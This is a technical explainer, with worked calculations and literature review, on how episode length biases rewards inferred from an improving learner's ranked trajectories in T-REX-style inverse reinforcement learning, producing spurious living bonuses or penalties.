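# Episode length and survival bias in rewards extrapolated from improving agents

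## Inferring rewards from a learner's progress, and why episode length interferes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A person normally writes the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Reward extrapolation is a form of inverse reinforcement learning for demonstrators who are not yet very good. It fits a reward consistent with a ranking of their attempts, then trains a new agent on that reward in the hope that the agent will outperform the best attempt. An agent in the middle of training is a convenient source of ranked attempts because its later attempts are usually better than its earlier ones.

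Attempts also often change in length as an agent learns. An agent learning to walk stays up longer before it falls, while one learning to find an exit reaches it sooner. A reward that adds or subtracts a fixed amount at every moment, whatever the agent does, can then match the ranking as well as the reward that drove the learning does. The inferred reward may be little more than that constant, and an agent trained on it may learn to stay alive, or to finish, without learning the rest of the task.

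### States, rewards and the end of an episode

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the *agent* as the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* as everything outside it. At each discrete *time step*, the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

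For example, Gymnasium, an open-source library of standard tasks, includes *Cart Pole*, in which an agent balances a pole hinged on a cart. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). The two actions push the cart left or right, and the reward is +1 at every step.

An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, a *trajectory* is the record of it, and *episode length* is the number of time steps in the episode. A pole episode *terminates*, meaning it ends because of something that happened in it, if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart runs too far from the centre. If 500 steps pass without a failure, a *time limit* stops the episode, and Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes a separate signal, truncation, for that case. A task has a *variable horizon* if behaviour affects episode length and a *fixed horizon* if every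 episode lasts the same number of steps.

The *return* of a trajectory with $T$ steps is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

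Theoretical work often requires episodes that go on forever. An episode that ends can be extended with an *absorbing state*, a formal state that the agent enters at termination and never leaves. A second write-up of the pole task, also called *Cart Pole*, does this. Each step within bounds earns 1, and any breach moves the system into a terminal state where the reward is zero.

The absorbing state also explains why a constant reward can matter. If no episode ever terminates, a reward of $c$ at every step gives every policy the same return, $c/(1-\gamma)$, and so favours none. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study such tasks in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* and count the uniform reward among the degenerate solutions, because it cannot separate a demonstrator's behaviour from worse behaviour. With a zero-reward absorbing state, the reward is $c$ while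 the episode lasts and 0 afterwards, so it separates policies by how long their episodes last. A positive $c$ is a *living bonus* and a negative $c$ a *living penalty*. A reward has a *survival bias* if its form or sign creates an incentive, absent from the task itself, to prolong episodes. It has a *termination bias* if its form or sign creates such an incentive to end them early.

### How T-REX turns a ranking into a reward

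*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), the starting point for most later work on reward extrapolation. Earlier inverse reinforcement learning typically looked for a reward under which the demonstrations were close to optimal, so a poor demonstrator led to a poor agent. T-REX needs only a reward whose sum is higher over higher-ranked demonstrations. A single pair in which one trajectory ranks above the other rules out the useless reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration look optimal but gives every trajectory the same sum.

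The demonstrations came mostly from agents in training. For three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant), Brown and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved its policy every 5 steps over 500 training steps. Each saved copy, or *checkpoint*, produced one trajectory of 1,000 time steps. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 full episodes from checkpoints that were 50 training updates apart in most games. They then ranked the trajectories, usually by *ground-truth reward*, the task's actual score, which is not given to the reward learner. In other runs, they either had people rank pairs of videos or ranked the trajectories by order of training. The second method, called *time-ordered ranking*, needs no judge but assumes that later trajectories are better.

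A neural network $\hat r_\theta$ then learns to give each state a number. For the Atari games its input is four successive screen images with the score and the remaining lives masked out, since otherwise the network could simply read the score. The network's numbers, summed over a trajectory $\tau$, serve as its predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$, and the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such sums into the probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than trajectory $\tau_i$:

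$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\hat J(\tau_j) - \hat J(\tau_i)\right)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives about 0.99. Training adjusts the network to make the given rankings more probable, by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over the ranked pairs.

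Twelve trajectories yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore mostly compares *snippets*, short pieces of equal length from two trajectories, and gives each snippet the rank of the trajectory it came from. The robots' reward networks were trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. Most of the Atari networks were trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets of 50 to 100 observations, with a rule about where in the episode each snippet may start. The labels are noisy because a bad trajectory can contain a good stretch. Finally, a fresh PPO agent trains on the network's output (squashed into a narrow range for Atari) instead of the true reward.

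The results were strong for their time. The best of three T-REX training runs beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. But in Hero it scored zero, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. On the robots, time-ordered rankings gave results comparable to true rankings in most conditions.

### What has followed since 2019

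Researchers still use T-REX largely unchanged. *TROFI* (2025) applies it to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It trains the reward network on a ranked subset of the data, then uses the network to label every transition in the full set with a reward. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses T-REX to refine the reward for each step in the recorded trajectories of business software agents.

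Other work changes the source of the quality signal. D-REX, an early successor to T-REX, generates its own ranking by adding increasing amounts of noise to a demonstrator's policy. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long adversarial tasks. It attributes T-REX's failures in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge to the games' complexity and the difficulty of comparing different sections of a long task. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replace pairwise comparisons with ratings in ordered categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".

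Robotics researchers now apply the assumption that later is better to the states within a single attempt. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey reward models that estimate how far a task has advanced. They note that methods trained on the order of events in successful demonstrations often assume that later states are closer to completion. One such model, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), learns to label frame $t$ of a $T$-frame expert video with progress $t/T$. It also learns from comparisons between whole trajectories, including failed ones. Liang and colleagues sample both videos in a comparison down to eight frames, because the model might otherwise use length as a proxy for quality.

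Some recent methods do not use rankings. Kim and colleagues assume a stated upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, and keep only the rewards consistent with all of these limits. They also prove that there are datasets from which their method recovers a nearly correct set of rewards, while a Bradley–Terry estimator of the T-REX type learns a reward that misestimates the optimal policy by at least a fixed amount. The proof does not show how often real data look like this.

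In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) infer each demonstrator's skill from the data. They train a classifier to tell which demonstrator produced each state and action, and use a few expert answers to determine which group is the good one. Their agent then trains on the reward $-\log(1-f)$, where $f$ is the estimated probability that an action in a given state is optimal. This reward is always positive, so in a variable-horizon task its sum grows with every step, however mediocre. Giving up rankings therefore does not by itself remove the influence of episode length.

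### A pole, a hill and a constant

Suppose someone trains an agent on the pole task, saves four checkpoints and records one episode from each, then does the same for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, in which a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. On the steepest part of the slope, gravity pulls the car back two and a half times as hard as the engine pushes, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The episode terminates when the car reaches the flag, or a time limit stops it at 200 steps. The episode lengths in this table are invented for illustration.

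| Checkpoint | Pole: episode length | Sum at +1 per step | Hill: episode length | Sum at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 20 | 20 | 200 | −200 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 170 | −170 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 130 | −130 |
| 4 (latest) | 500 | 500 | 110 | −110 |

A reward of +1 per step ranks the pole episodes correctly, and −1 per step does the same for the hill, although neither reward depends on angle, velocity or position. On the pole, checkpoint 2's return is 40 higher than checkpoint 1's, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the correct order a probability within $10^{-17}$ of 1. With a bonus of only 0.1 per step, the difference is 4 and the probability is still 0.98. The ranking therefore rules out the all-zero reward but does not rule out a living bonus whenever better episodes are also longer.

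Even here, a constant reward cannot rank checkpoints whose episodes last equally long. If two early checkpoints both leave the car in the valley until the time limit, both score −200, although one car may have climbed much higher than the other. A reward that measured height could still rank them. Checkpoints also tie on the pole task once they both reach 500 steps.

In these two tasks the constant is also correct. Gymnasium gives a reward of +1 per step for the pole and −1 per step for the hill. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, reward learning in both tasks therefore comes down to a single bit, the sign of the reward. If the signs were swapped, the best policy would be to drop the pole in one task and leave the car on the valley floor in the other. The task-specific information is in the termination rules, which a person designed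 and which end the episode on failure for the pole and on success for the hill. A reward learner can therefore do very well on both tasks while showing only that it can find the sign.

The constant stops being correct once the task includes something the termination rule leaves out. Suppose the pole agent's trainer also wants the cart to shuttle between two marks on the track. Episodes still lengthen during training, so +1 per step still ranks them, but an agent trained on +1 per step will balance the pole and has no reason to shuttle. Or suppose the valley has a cliff on its left side, and going over it also ends the episode. The improving car reaches the flag sooner and sooner, so −1 per step ranks its episodes correctly, but an agent trained on that penalty will go over the cliff if it is closer than the flag.

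### Staying alive serves many goals

The shuttling cart is an example of a general pattern. Most things an agent might be trying to do take time, and the agent can do no more of them once its episode ends. We should therefore expect an improving agent to survive longer under a wide range of goals, so longer survival is little evidence of which of those goals it has.

Gymnasium's pole task, for example, has two official rewards. The default gives +1 per step, and the alternative gives 0 at every step until the pole falls and −1 at the step where it falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall lowers the return under the alternative by about 0.82 after 20 steps but only about 0.13 after 200, so postponing the fall increases the return under both rewards. An observer who sees only that episodes grow longer cannot tell which of the two the agent trained on.

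T-REX's robots are supposed to run forward as fast as possible without falling. A robot that has fallen covers no more ground, so staying upright helps a runner as much as it helps an agent that only wants to stay upright. If the observation "episodes got longer" is about equally likely under both goals, it should leave an observer's opinion about them where it was. Evidence that does tell them apart has to come from behaviour on which the goals disagree. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps is ideal for the second goal and useless for the first, and comparing it with a robot that runs for 1,000 steps settles the matter because length is the same on both sides. (Brown and colleagues' robot trajectories all had this common length, so the number of steps could not have given away their rank.)

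Even when episode length is fixed, how much an observer can infer about a learner's reward depends heavily on what is assumed about how the learner improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches an agent learn within one episode of fixed length and tries to infer its reward. If the learner's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero over time, the observer can work out which behaviour is best, roughly by copying what the learner last did in each state. Under this assumption, however, no method can guarantee recovery of the reward values, since in the worst case the observer's accumulated error keeps growing in proportion to the time spent watching. The values can be recovered, up to a fixed normalisation, under the stronger assumption that the learner chooses actions with probabilities tied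 to their estimated value and that those estimates converge on the truth.

The problem may appear in T-REX's own results on Pong. The best demonstration lost by 6 points and the average one by nearly 16. Among games like these, longer ones are plausibly closer, since a weak player loses quickly. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward overfitted to these demonstrations and gave higher values to longer games without a clear win or loss. The resulting agent scored better than every demonstration but still lost by 2 points on average. Brown and colleagues did not isolate episode length as the cause, and the explanation must be more complicated than the sums in the table, because T-REX trained its Pong reward on snippets, and any constant reward per step gives two snippets of equal length the same total.

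## When a ranking can be explained by episode length alone

When the Bradley–Terry model compares whole episodes, a constant reward turns every comparison of quality into a comparison of length. With a reward of $c$ at each step, an episode of $T$ steps has a predicted return of $cT$, so the probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than trajectory $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \sigma\big(c\,(T_j - T_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

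The function $\sigma$ is the *sigmoid*, which maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the two episodes last 200 and 600 steps and the living bonus is only 0.01 per step. The predicted returns are 2 and 6. Even this small bonus adds up to a difference of 4 over the 400 extra steps, so the model assigns the longer episode a 98% chance of being better.

To see which $c$ training would choose, let $d_k$ be the length of the better episode in pair $k$ minus the length of the worse one. The loss is then

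$$L(c) = \sum_k \log\left(1 + e^{-c\,d_k}\right)$$

If the better episode is longer in every pair, every term shrinks as $c$ grows, and the loss falls towards zero. No value of $c$ is best, because a larger bonus always fits slightly better. In practice, $c$ stops growing when training ends or when a penalty on large weights limits it. If the better episode is always shorter, the same thing happens with a penalty for each step. In both cases, a reward that ignores the states can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

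Real rankings usually contain some discordant pairs, in which length gives the wrong order. The loss then grows without limit as $c$ moves far enough in either direction, so its minimum is at a finite $c$. Suppose the better episode is 100 steps longer in nine pairs out of ten and 100 steps shorter in the tenth. The best constant satisfies $\sigma(100c) = 0.9$, which gives $c \approx 0.022$. The average loss per pair falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.325, so the constant removes more than half of the loss even though length gives the wrong order for a tenth of the pairs.

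The slope of the loss at $c = 0$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k d_k$, so the best constant $c$ is positive whenever better episodes are longer on average, however many exceptions there are. Each pair of equal-length episodes adds 0.693 to the loss, whatever the value of $c$.

### Why adding a constant can change the task

A learned reward is usually more like a constant plus a term that depends on the state, and whether the constant matters depends on the horizon. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Adding $c$ to every reward in a task without discounting raises the return of a $T$-step trajectory by $cT$. If all trajectories from a given state have the same length, their returns all rise by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. But if the agent's behaviour affects the length, it also affects how much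 the return rises. In their small grid world, as in the hill example, changing the reward per step from $-1$ to $+1$ makes it best never to reach the goal.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse a ranking even if the reward's sign doesn't flip. Suppose one way of doing a task earns 10 in 4 steps and another earns 6 in 12 steps. Adding $c$ per step changes these totals to $10 + 4c$ and $6 + 12c$, so the slower way earns more once $c$ exceeds 0.5. If both ways took 12 steps, no value of $c$ could change their order.

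Replacing the reward $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a > 0$, preserves the order of trajectories of equal length but can change the order when lengths differ, because $b$ adds $bT$ to the return of a trajectory of length $T$. The common claim that preferences are "invariant to affine transformations" of the reward therefore holds only when lengths are equal. (Under the Bradley–Terry model, $a$ also changes how certain the preferences are, but not their order.) Preferences are invariant to positive affine transformations of the return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) start from the classical result that preferences between probability distributions over outcomes are unchanged by any positive affine transformation of utility. They take the return as the utility and prove that the reward on each step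 can be scaled by a positive factor, modified by a restricted kind of *potential shaping*, and changed arbitrarily on transitions the agent can never reach, but that a constant cannot be freely added to every step.

Potential shaping comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. As Skalse and colleagues restate it, one assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Terminal states must have potential zero. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, so the change in return depends only on where the trajectory starts, and the optimal policies stay the same in every environment. (The restriction in the result on preferences is that all starting states have the same potential.)

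A bonus for each step of survival doesn't change the task if termination gives the agent the discounted sum of the bonuses it would have received in an endless episode. Potential-based shaping does this when terminal states have zero potential and all other states have potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. It then adds $c$ to each ordinary step and $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the step that ends the episode. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives an extra 1 per ordinary step and an extra 100 for terminating, so the discounted return of every episode rises by exactly 100, regardless of length. A plain living bonus adds no such reward at termination, so an agent that terminates loses the bonuses it would have received by continuing.

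### Whole episodes of unequal length

Comparing episodes of different lengths should be a good way to learn the right constant living bonus. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge compares whole trajectories with exactly the noise assumed by the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited data determine the reward up to shaping and unreachable transitions. A wrong living bonus would make some predicted probabilities differ from those observed in the data.

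Knox and colleagues relied on the same fact when they collected human preferences for a delivery game on a grid. Most moves deducted 1 or 2 points as a sort of petrol cost. In the first round, the two three-step segments in each pair always contained the same number of moves before any termination, which seemed to leave no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. They therefore added pairs whose segments terminate at different times.

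Time-ordered rankings lack the error rates that the proof needs. Skalse and colleagues assume that the judge sees each pair many times and sometimes errs, more often when the returns are close, so the error rate reveals how far apart the returns are. A time-ordered label is the same every time because it records only which trajectory came from a later checkpoint, and a barely better trajectory gets the same label as a far better one. Without error rates, only the order remains, and the previous derivation showed that a constant can easily reproduce an order.

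A second difficulty is that length may move together with the thing the task rewards. Imagine a robot that always runs forward at 0.05 metres per step, and during training only learns to fall later. Let the reward be $w$ times the distance covered in a step, plus a constant $c$. Each pair of episodes then differs in predicted return by

$$(0.05\,w + c)\,(T_j - T_i)$$

The ranking can only constrain the sum $0.05w + c$. A reward with $w = 20$ and $c = 0$ depends only on distance, one with $w = 0$ and $c = 1$ depends only on survival, and one with $w = -20$ and $c = 2$ rewards survival but penalizes forward movement. For any given pair, all three give the same probability. An agent trained on the third would receive 2 per step for standing still and 3 per step for running backwards at the old speed. Episodes in which the robot ran at different speeds for the same number of steps would distinguish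 the three rewards.

A neural network can represent the constant with the *bias* that its last layer usually includes, a number added to the output whatever the input. For the 200- and 600-step episodes, raising the bias by 0.01 raises the predicted difference by 4. Training on whole episodes would probably find this solution early, because learning to recognise a useful pattern in the images takes many coordinated changes to the weights. This is a plausible guess about optimisation, and the algebra doesn't depend on it.

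T-REX mostly avoided training on whole episodes, but in Enduro, a car-racing game, training on short snippets produced an agent that scored no points. Brown and colleagues therefore used 2,000 pairs of full trajectories for that game, cropping up to five frames from the start of each and keeping only every third to sixth frame. Dropping frames this way shrinks a difference in length but doesn't remove it, so the Enduro reward could have learned a living bonus directly. It must also have learned something else, because the resulting agent scored 587 while the best demonstration scored 84, and an agent later trained with a reward only for survival scored nothing in Enduro.

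Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), who introduced D-REX in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, write that a strict ranking eliminates "a constant, or all-zero reward function". This is true of the all-zero reward, but the ranking eliminates a non-zero constant only if, in some pair, the episodes are equally long or the difference in length gives the lower-ranked one the higher return.

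### Equal-length snippets and what happens afterwards

Cutting snippets of equal length seems to solve the problem, because a constant reward per step then adds the same total to both sums and cannot help fit the labels. Any improvement on guessing must come from differences between states. This counts in T-REX's favour, because it means its Atari networks learned more from equal-length snippets than a constant bonus for survival.

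Because the constant cancels out of the loss, training cannot correct it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output bias is exactly zero, so the bias keeps its initial value unless a penalty on large weights changes it. Two networks that fit the snippets equally well may differ by any constant. Knox and colleagues prove this for the partial return model and note that the choice between such rewards is arbitrary. They suggest this is part of the reason researchers so often force their tasks to have a fixed horizon. In their own grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the model did "catastrophically poorly" until they added transitions from the absorbing state to the data.

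An agent still has to train on a definite reward, so a later step in the pipeline sets the constant, whether or not anyone considered its effect on survival. For Atari games, T-REX and D-REX both pass the network's score through a sigmoid before giving it to the reinforcement learning algorithm. This is meant to keep rewards in a manageable range, but it also makes the reward at every step positive.

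Passing a network's scores through a sigmoid can give a long stay in a bad state a higher return than a short stay in a good one, even when the network ranks the two states correctly. If the network scores the bad state at −2 and the good state at +2, the sigmoid turns these into rewards of 0.119 and 0.881. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in the bad state forever collects $0.119/0.01 = 11.9$, while an agent that spends five steps in the good state before the episode ends collects 4.3. Without the sigmoid, the returns would be −200 and +9.8.

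The result also depends on the constant that the snippets did not determine. Each row of this table adds a different constant to both scores, and the rewards in all three rows fit equal-length snippets equally well.

| Constant added | Bad state: score → reward | Good state: score → reward | Bad state for ever | Five good steps, then termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 → 0.119 | +2 → 0.881 | 11.9 | 4.3 |
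| +5 | +3 → 0.953 | +7 → 0.999 | 95.3 | 4.9 |
| −5 | −7 → 0.0009 | −3 → 0.047 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

With +5, the two states' rewards differ by less than 5% after the sigmoid, so the agent is effectively training on +1 per step. With −5, the good steps give the higher return even though they end in termination. Every step's reward is still positive, so a survival bias remains in that row, but it is too weak to reverse this choice.

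The sigmoid always gives a better state a higher reward, but it can still change the order of trajectory fragments of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues show that if a change to a reward preserves the order of all fragments, including those of different lengths, then on transitions that can occur it must preserve the order of individual rewards and map zero to zero. The sigmoid maps zero to 0.5. Steps that had zero or negative reward therefore get positive reward, so making an episode longer increases its total reward.

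The experiments on simulated robots handled the constant differently. In T-REX, Brown and colleagues divided each network's output by its standard deviation, which rescales the constant but doesn't change its sign. In D-REX, they normalised the robots' reward with a running mean as well as a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean makes the average reward per step zero, so below-average steps get negative reward, and an agent that can't reach better ones would gain by ending the episode. The mean also changes as the agent improves. None of these procedures uses information about the task to set how much reward a time step should give.

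Brown and colleagues raise the sigmoid problem in the D-REX paper. They worried that its positive output might be all an agent needs to do well on Atari, where staying alive usually helps, so they ran an agent on +1 per step to check. They also report that in an earlier version of the method, the learned reward often gave a small positive amount for just staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected it almost indefinitely. To fix this, they added four 500-step demonstrations of doing nothing at the bottom of the ranking. This can greatly lower the score of an idle screen, as in the last row of the table, but the sigmoid's output stays positive however low the score is.

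D-REX's snippets may not have been equal in length. The Atari recipe crops each trajectory to between 50 and 200 frames, while the robot recipe caps snippets at 50 steps and sets no minimum. Unequal lengths help if they are random and unrelated to rank, because a large constant in the per-step reward would then produce confident predictions based on length that are wrong about half the time, and training would shrink the constant. They don't help when bad episodes are very short. A robot that falls after 20 steps can't provide a 50-step snippet, so the snippet's length partly reveals its rank.

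A snippet also omits what happens after it. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct small tasks in which a good and a bad first action lead to identical windows of a fixed length and differ only at the end of the episode. No method that uses only the windows can tell the actions apart, even with unlimited data. They study learning policies from recorded data and assume that the windows exclude the decisive moments, so the result shows only what can happen. The same applies to a snippet cut from just before a fall, which may look just like one from a safe run.

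Another way to recover the constant is to change what a preference measures. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. For a segment in a task without randomness, regret is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, illustrates the difference with two segments in a task that costs 1 per step. Both sum to −2, so partial return is indifferent between them.

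Suppose both segments start five steps from the goal, and one moves two steps closer while the other moves two steps away. With a penalty of 1 per step, the first has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ and the second $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$, so a regret model of the Bradley–Terry form prefers the first with probability 0.98. If the penalty becomes a bonus of 1 per step, the best policy changes, and so do the regrets. Equal-length segments therefore carry information about the constant under this model, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward with the correct optimal policies. However, the learner must estimate the best achievable return for every candidate reward while it is still learning the reward, which T-REX does not have to do.

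### States that only appear late

A network trained on equal-length snippets can also learn a survival bonus from what the states look like. Long episodes contain states that short ones never reach. If better episodes are longer, their snippets will show late states more often, and the network can learn that late-looking states are good. This reward varies from state to state, so it doesn't cancel when two snippets are compared, as a constant bonus per step would.

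Suppose the worse of two episodes lasts 200 steps and the better one lasts 600, and we cut a 50-step snippet from a random place in each. The worse episode's snippet starts between steps 0 and 150, and the better episode's snippet starts between steps 0 and 550. The better episode's snippet starts later about 86% of the time. A reward that rises with elapsed time would therefore rank most pairs correctly, even though both snippets have the same length.

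T-REX's sampling rule for Atari strengthens the signal. Brown and colleagues first choose a snippet from the worse trajectory, starting at time $t_i$, then an equally long snippet from the better trajectory, starting at $t_j \geq t_i$. They found that this worked better than random pairing. They suggest this is probably because it avoids comparing a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, which might favour the bad game, and because it encourages a reward that keeps increasing as the agent makes progress. Both reasons are sensible if the goal is to reward progress through the game.

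The rule also means that the better snippet never starts earlier than the worse one. In the example, this raises the share of pairs that a reward rising with elapsed time orders correctly from 86% to 100%, apart from ties. Under the rule, such a reward also orders every pair correctly, apart from ties, when the two episodes are equally long. With random pairing, elapsed time would be useless in that case because each snippet would be equally likely to be the later one. Matching episode lengths would therefore not remove this signal while the rule applies, unless the starting times were matched too. D-REX uses the same constraint, with the less noisy episode taking the place of the higher-ranked one.

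How much this matters depends on whether the network can infer how far an episode has progressed. Its only input is four frames, and the T-REX experiments masked several displays that could have indicated elapsed time, including the score and lives, the sector number in Beam Rider, the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the position of the car in Enduro. In some games, other parts of the screen still show progress. In Breakout the wall loses bricks, and in Space Invaders the aliens disappear. When Brown and colleagues searched for the frames that the learned rewards scored lowest, they found an untouched wall in Breakout and the start of a game in Space Invaders. The highest-scoring frames showed many bricks gone and every alien destroyed. In Q\*bert the highest-scoring frame came from the second level.

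These pictures fit both explanations. Broken bricks show that time has passed, but breaking them is also how the player scores, so a reward for them is a good reward for Breakout. An agent can't earn it by keeping the ball out of play, because the wall stays intact however long the agent waits. The D-REX reward for Enduro may depend on a more problematic kind of feature, one that changes without any effort by the agent. Its highest-scoring frame shows the car passing into a new section of the track, with a visible change in lighting. A single frame can't show whether the light changes because the car has overtaken its rivals and driven on, in which case the reward tracks skill, or because the game's own clock has advanced, in which case the agent is rewarded for waiting.

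### The ranking as evidence

A short calculation makes exact the earlier point that longer survival says little about a learner's goal. Let one hypothesis be that the learner trained on the task reward, and the other that it trained on a living bonus. If the task reward gives the observed order of pair $k$ probability $p_k$ and the living bonus gives it $q_k$, and the pairs are independent, the *likelihood ratio* is

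$$\frac{P(\text{ranking} \mid \text{task reward})}{P(\text{ranking} \mid \text{living bonus})} = \prod_k \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

When the task reward and the living bonus both give a pair a probability of 0.98, that pair doesn't change the odds between them, and neither do sixty-six such pairs. An observer who started out thinking the task reward ten times as likely as the living bonus should still think so afterwards, based only on that starting assumption. More checkpoints don't help if they continue the same pattern.

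In contrast, the D-REX paper has an encouraging result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each ranked pair rules out the weights that would order it wrongly. Brown and colleagues show that if the pairs cut through the space of possible rewards at random, each one removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven pairs remove 99% of them. They acknowledge that nobody can sample pairs this way in practice. Pairs from an improving agent are far from random with respect to episode length. If one of the features is a constant, the reward that puts all its weight on that feature satisfies every pair in which the better episode is longer, so no number of such pairs can rule it out.

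The ratio changes when the two rewards assign different probabilities to the observed order. For a pair of equally long episodes, the living bonus gives either order a probability of 0.5. If the task reward gives the observed order a probability of 0.9, that pair multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and ten such pairs multiply it by about 357. This figure overstates the evidence because it assumes the pairs are independent. The 66 pairs in a T-REX ranking come from only 12 episodes, so one lucky game affects 11 comparisons. Even so, a few length-matched pairs can distinguish the two rewards better than any number of pairs in which length and score agree.

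Time-ordered rankings can also make the ratio favour the wrong reward. Their labels record which checkpoint is later, and survival may track training time more closely than the score does. Suppose the score varies so much between episodes that the task reward gives the later checkpoint only a 0.8 probability of ranking higher, while episode length grows steadily and the living bonus gives it 0.98. Twenty independent pairs would then favour the living bonus by about 58 to 1, even though the agent was trained on the score. The living bonus would fit the labels better because they rank checkpoints by training time rather than by performance.

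### When the constant belongs there

A learned living bonus can be the correct reward, as it is on the pole task. Even where survival isn't the goal, it may be most of what the task requires, and a constant bonus can then be an adequate approximation of the true reward. In the D-REX experiments, the agent that received +1 per step did better at Pong than the agent with the learned reward.

Whether a constant per-step bonus changes the ranking depends on its size. In the earlier example, with returns of 10 in 4 steps and 6 in 12 steps, the better option stays in first place if the spurious bonus is below 0.5 per step. Finding a small living bonus in a learned reward therefore doesn't show that the bonus changes what the agent does. To determine that, auditors also need to know the returns and episode lengths of the agent's other options.

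Treating every constant in a reward as contamination is also risky, because a constant can be part of the task. In the delivery game of Knox and colleagues, reaching the destination earns 50 points, and each move onto plain road loses 1. If a learner added one point to every move, so that a plain move scored zero, the agent would be indifferent between arriving after ten moves and arriving after a thousand. The game also has coins that never run out, and collecting one at best cancels the points lost by moving. After the same shift, each visit to a coin on plain road would earn a point, so an agent could eventually collect more points by repeatedly stepping on and off the coin than by making the delivery.

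## What a learner's policy updates reveal about a per-step reward

A ranking of checkpoints shows which policies are better but not how the policy changed between them. Those changes give an observer more information about the reward if the observer knows, or assumes, how the learner uses reward to update its policy. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update moves the policy in the direction that raises expected return fastest. Under this assumption, we can calculate exactly how a living bonus affects the updates.

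### The gradient of a constant

Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters and $J(\theta)$ its expected return. The *gradient* $\nabla J(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the expected return rises as that parameter increases. The learner's $k$-th update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha_k \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

where the *learning rate* $\alpha_k$ scales the step. If the reward is $c$ at every step, an undiscounted episode of $T$ steps returns $cT$, so

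$$\nabla J(\theta) = c\,\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[T]$$

A constant reward of $c$ per step adds $c$ times the gradient of expected episode length $T$ to the policy gradient. With discounting, $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. At a fixed horizon, every policy has the same expected episode length, so the added term is zero and expected updates cannot reveal a living bonus (a positive $c$), however many are observed. At a variable horizon, the term is generally not zero, and a living bonus moves the policy towards longer episodes.

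The formula that learners use to estimate gradients from experience shows where the effect comes from. It credits the reward at step $t$ to every action taken up to then:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \sum_{l \le t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_l \mid s_l)\Big]$$

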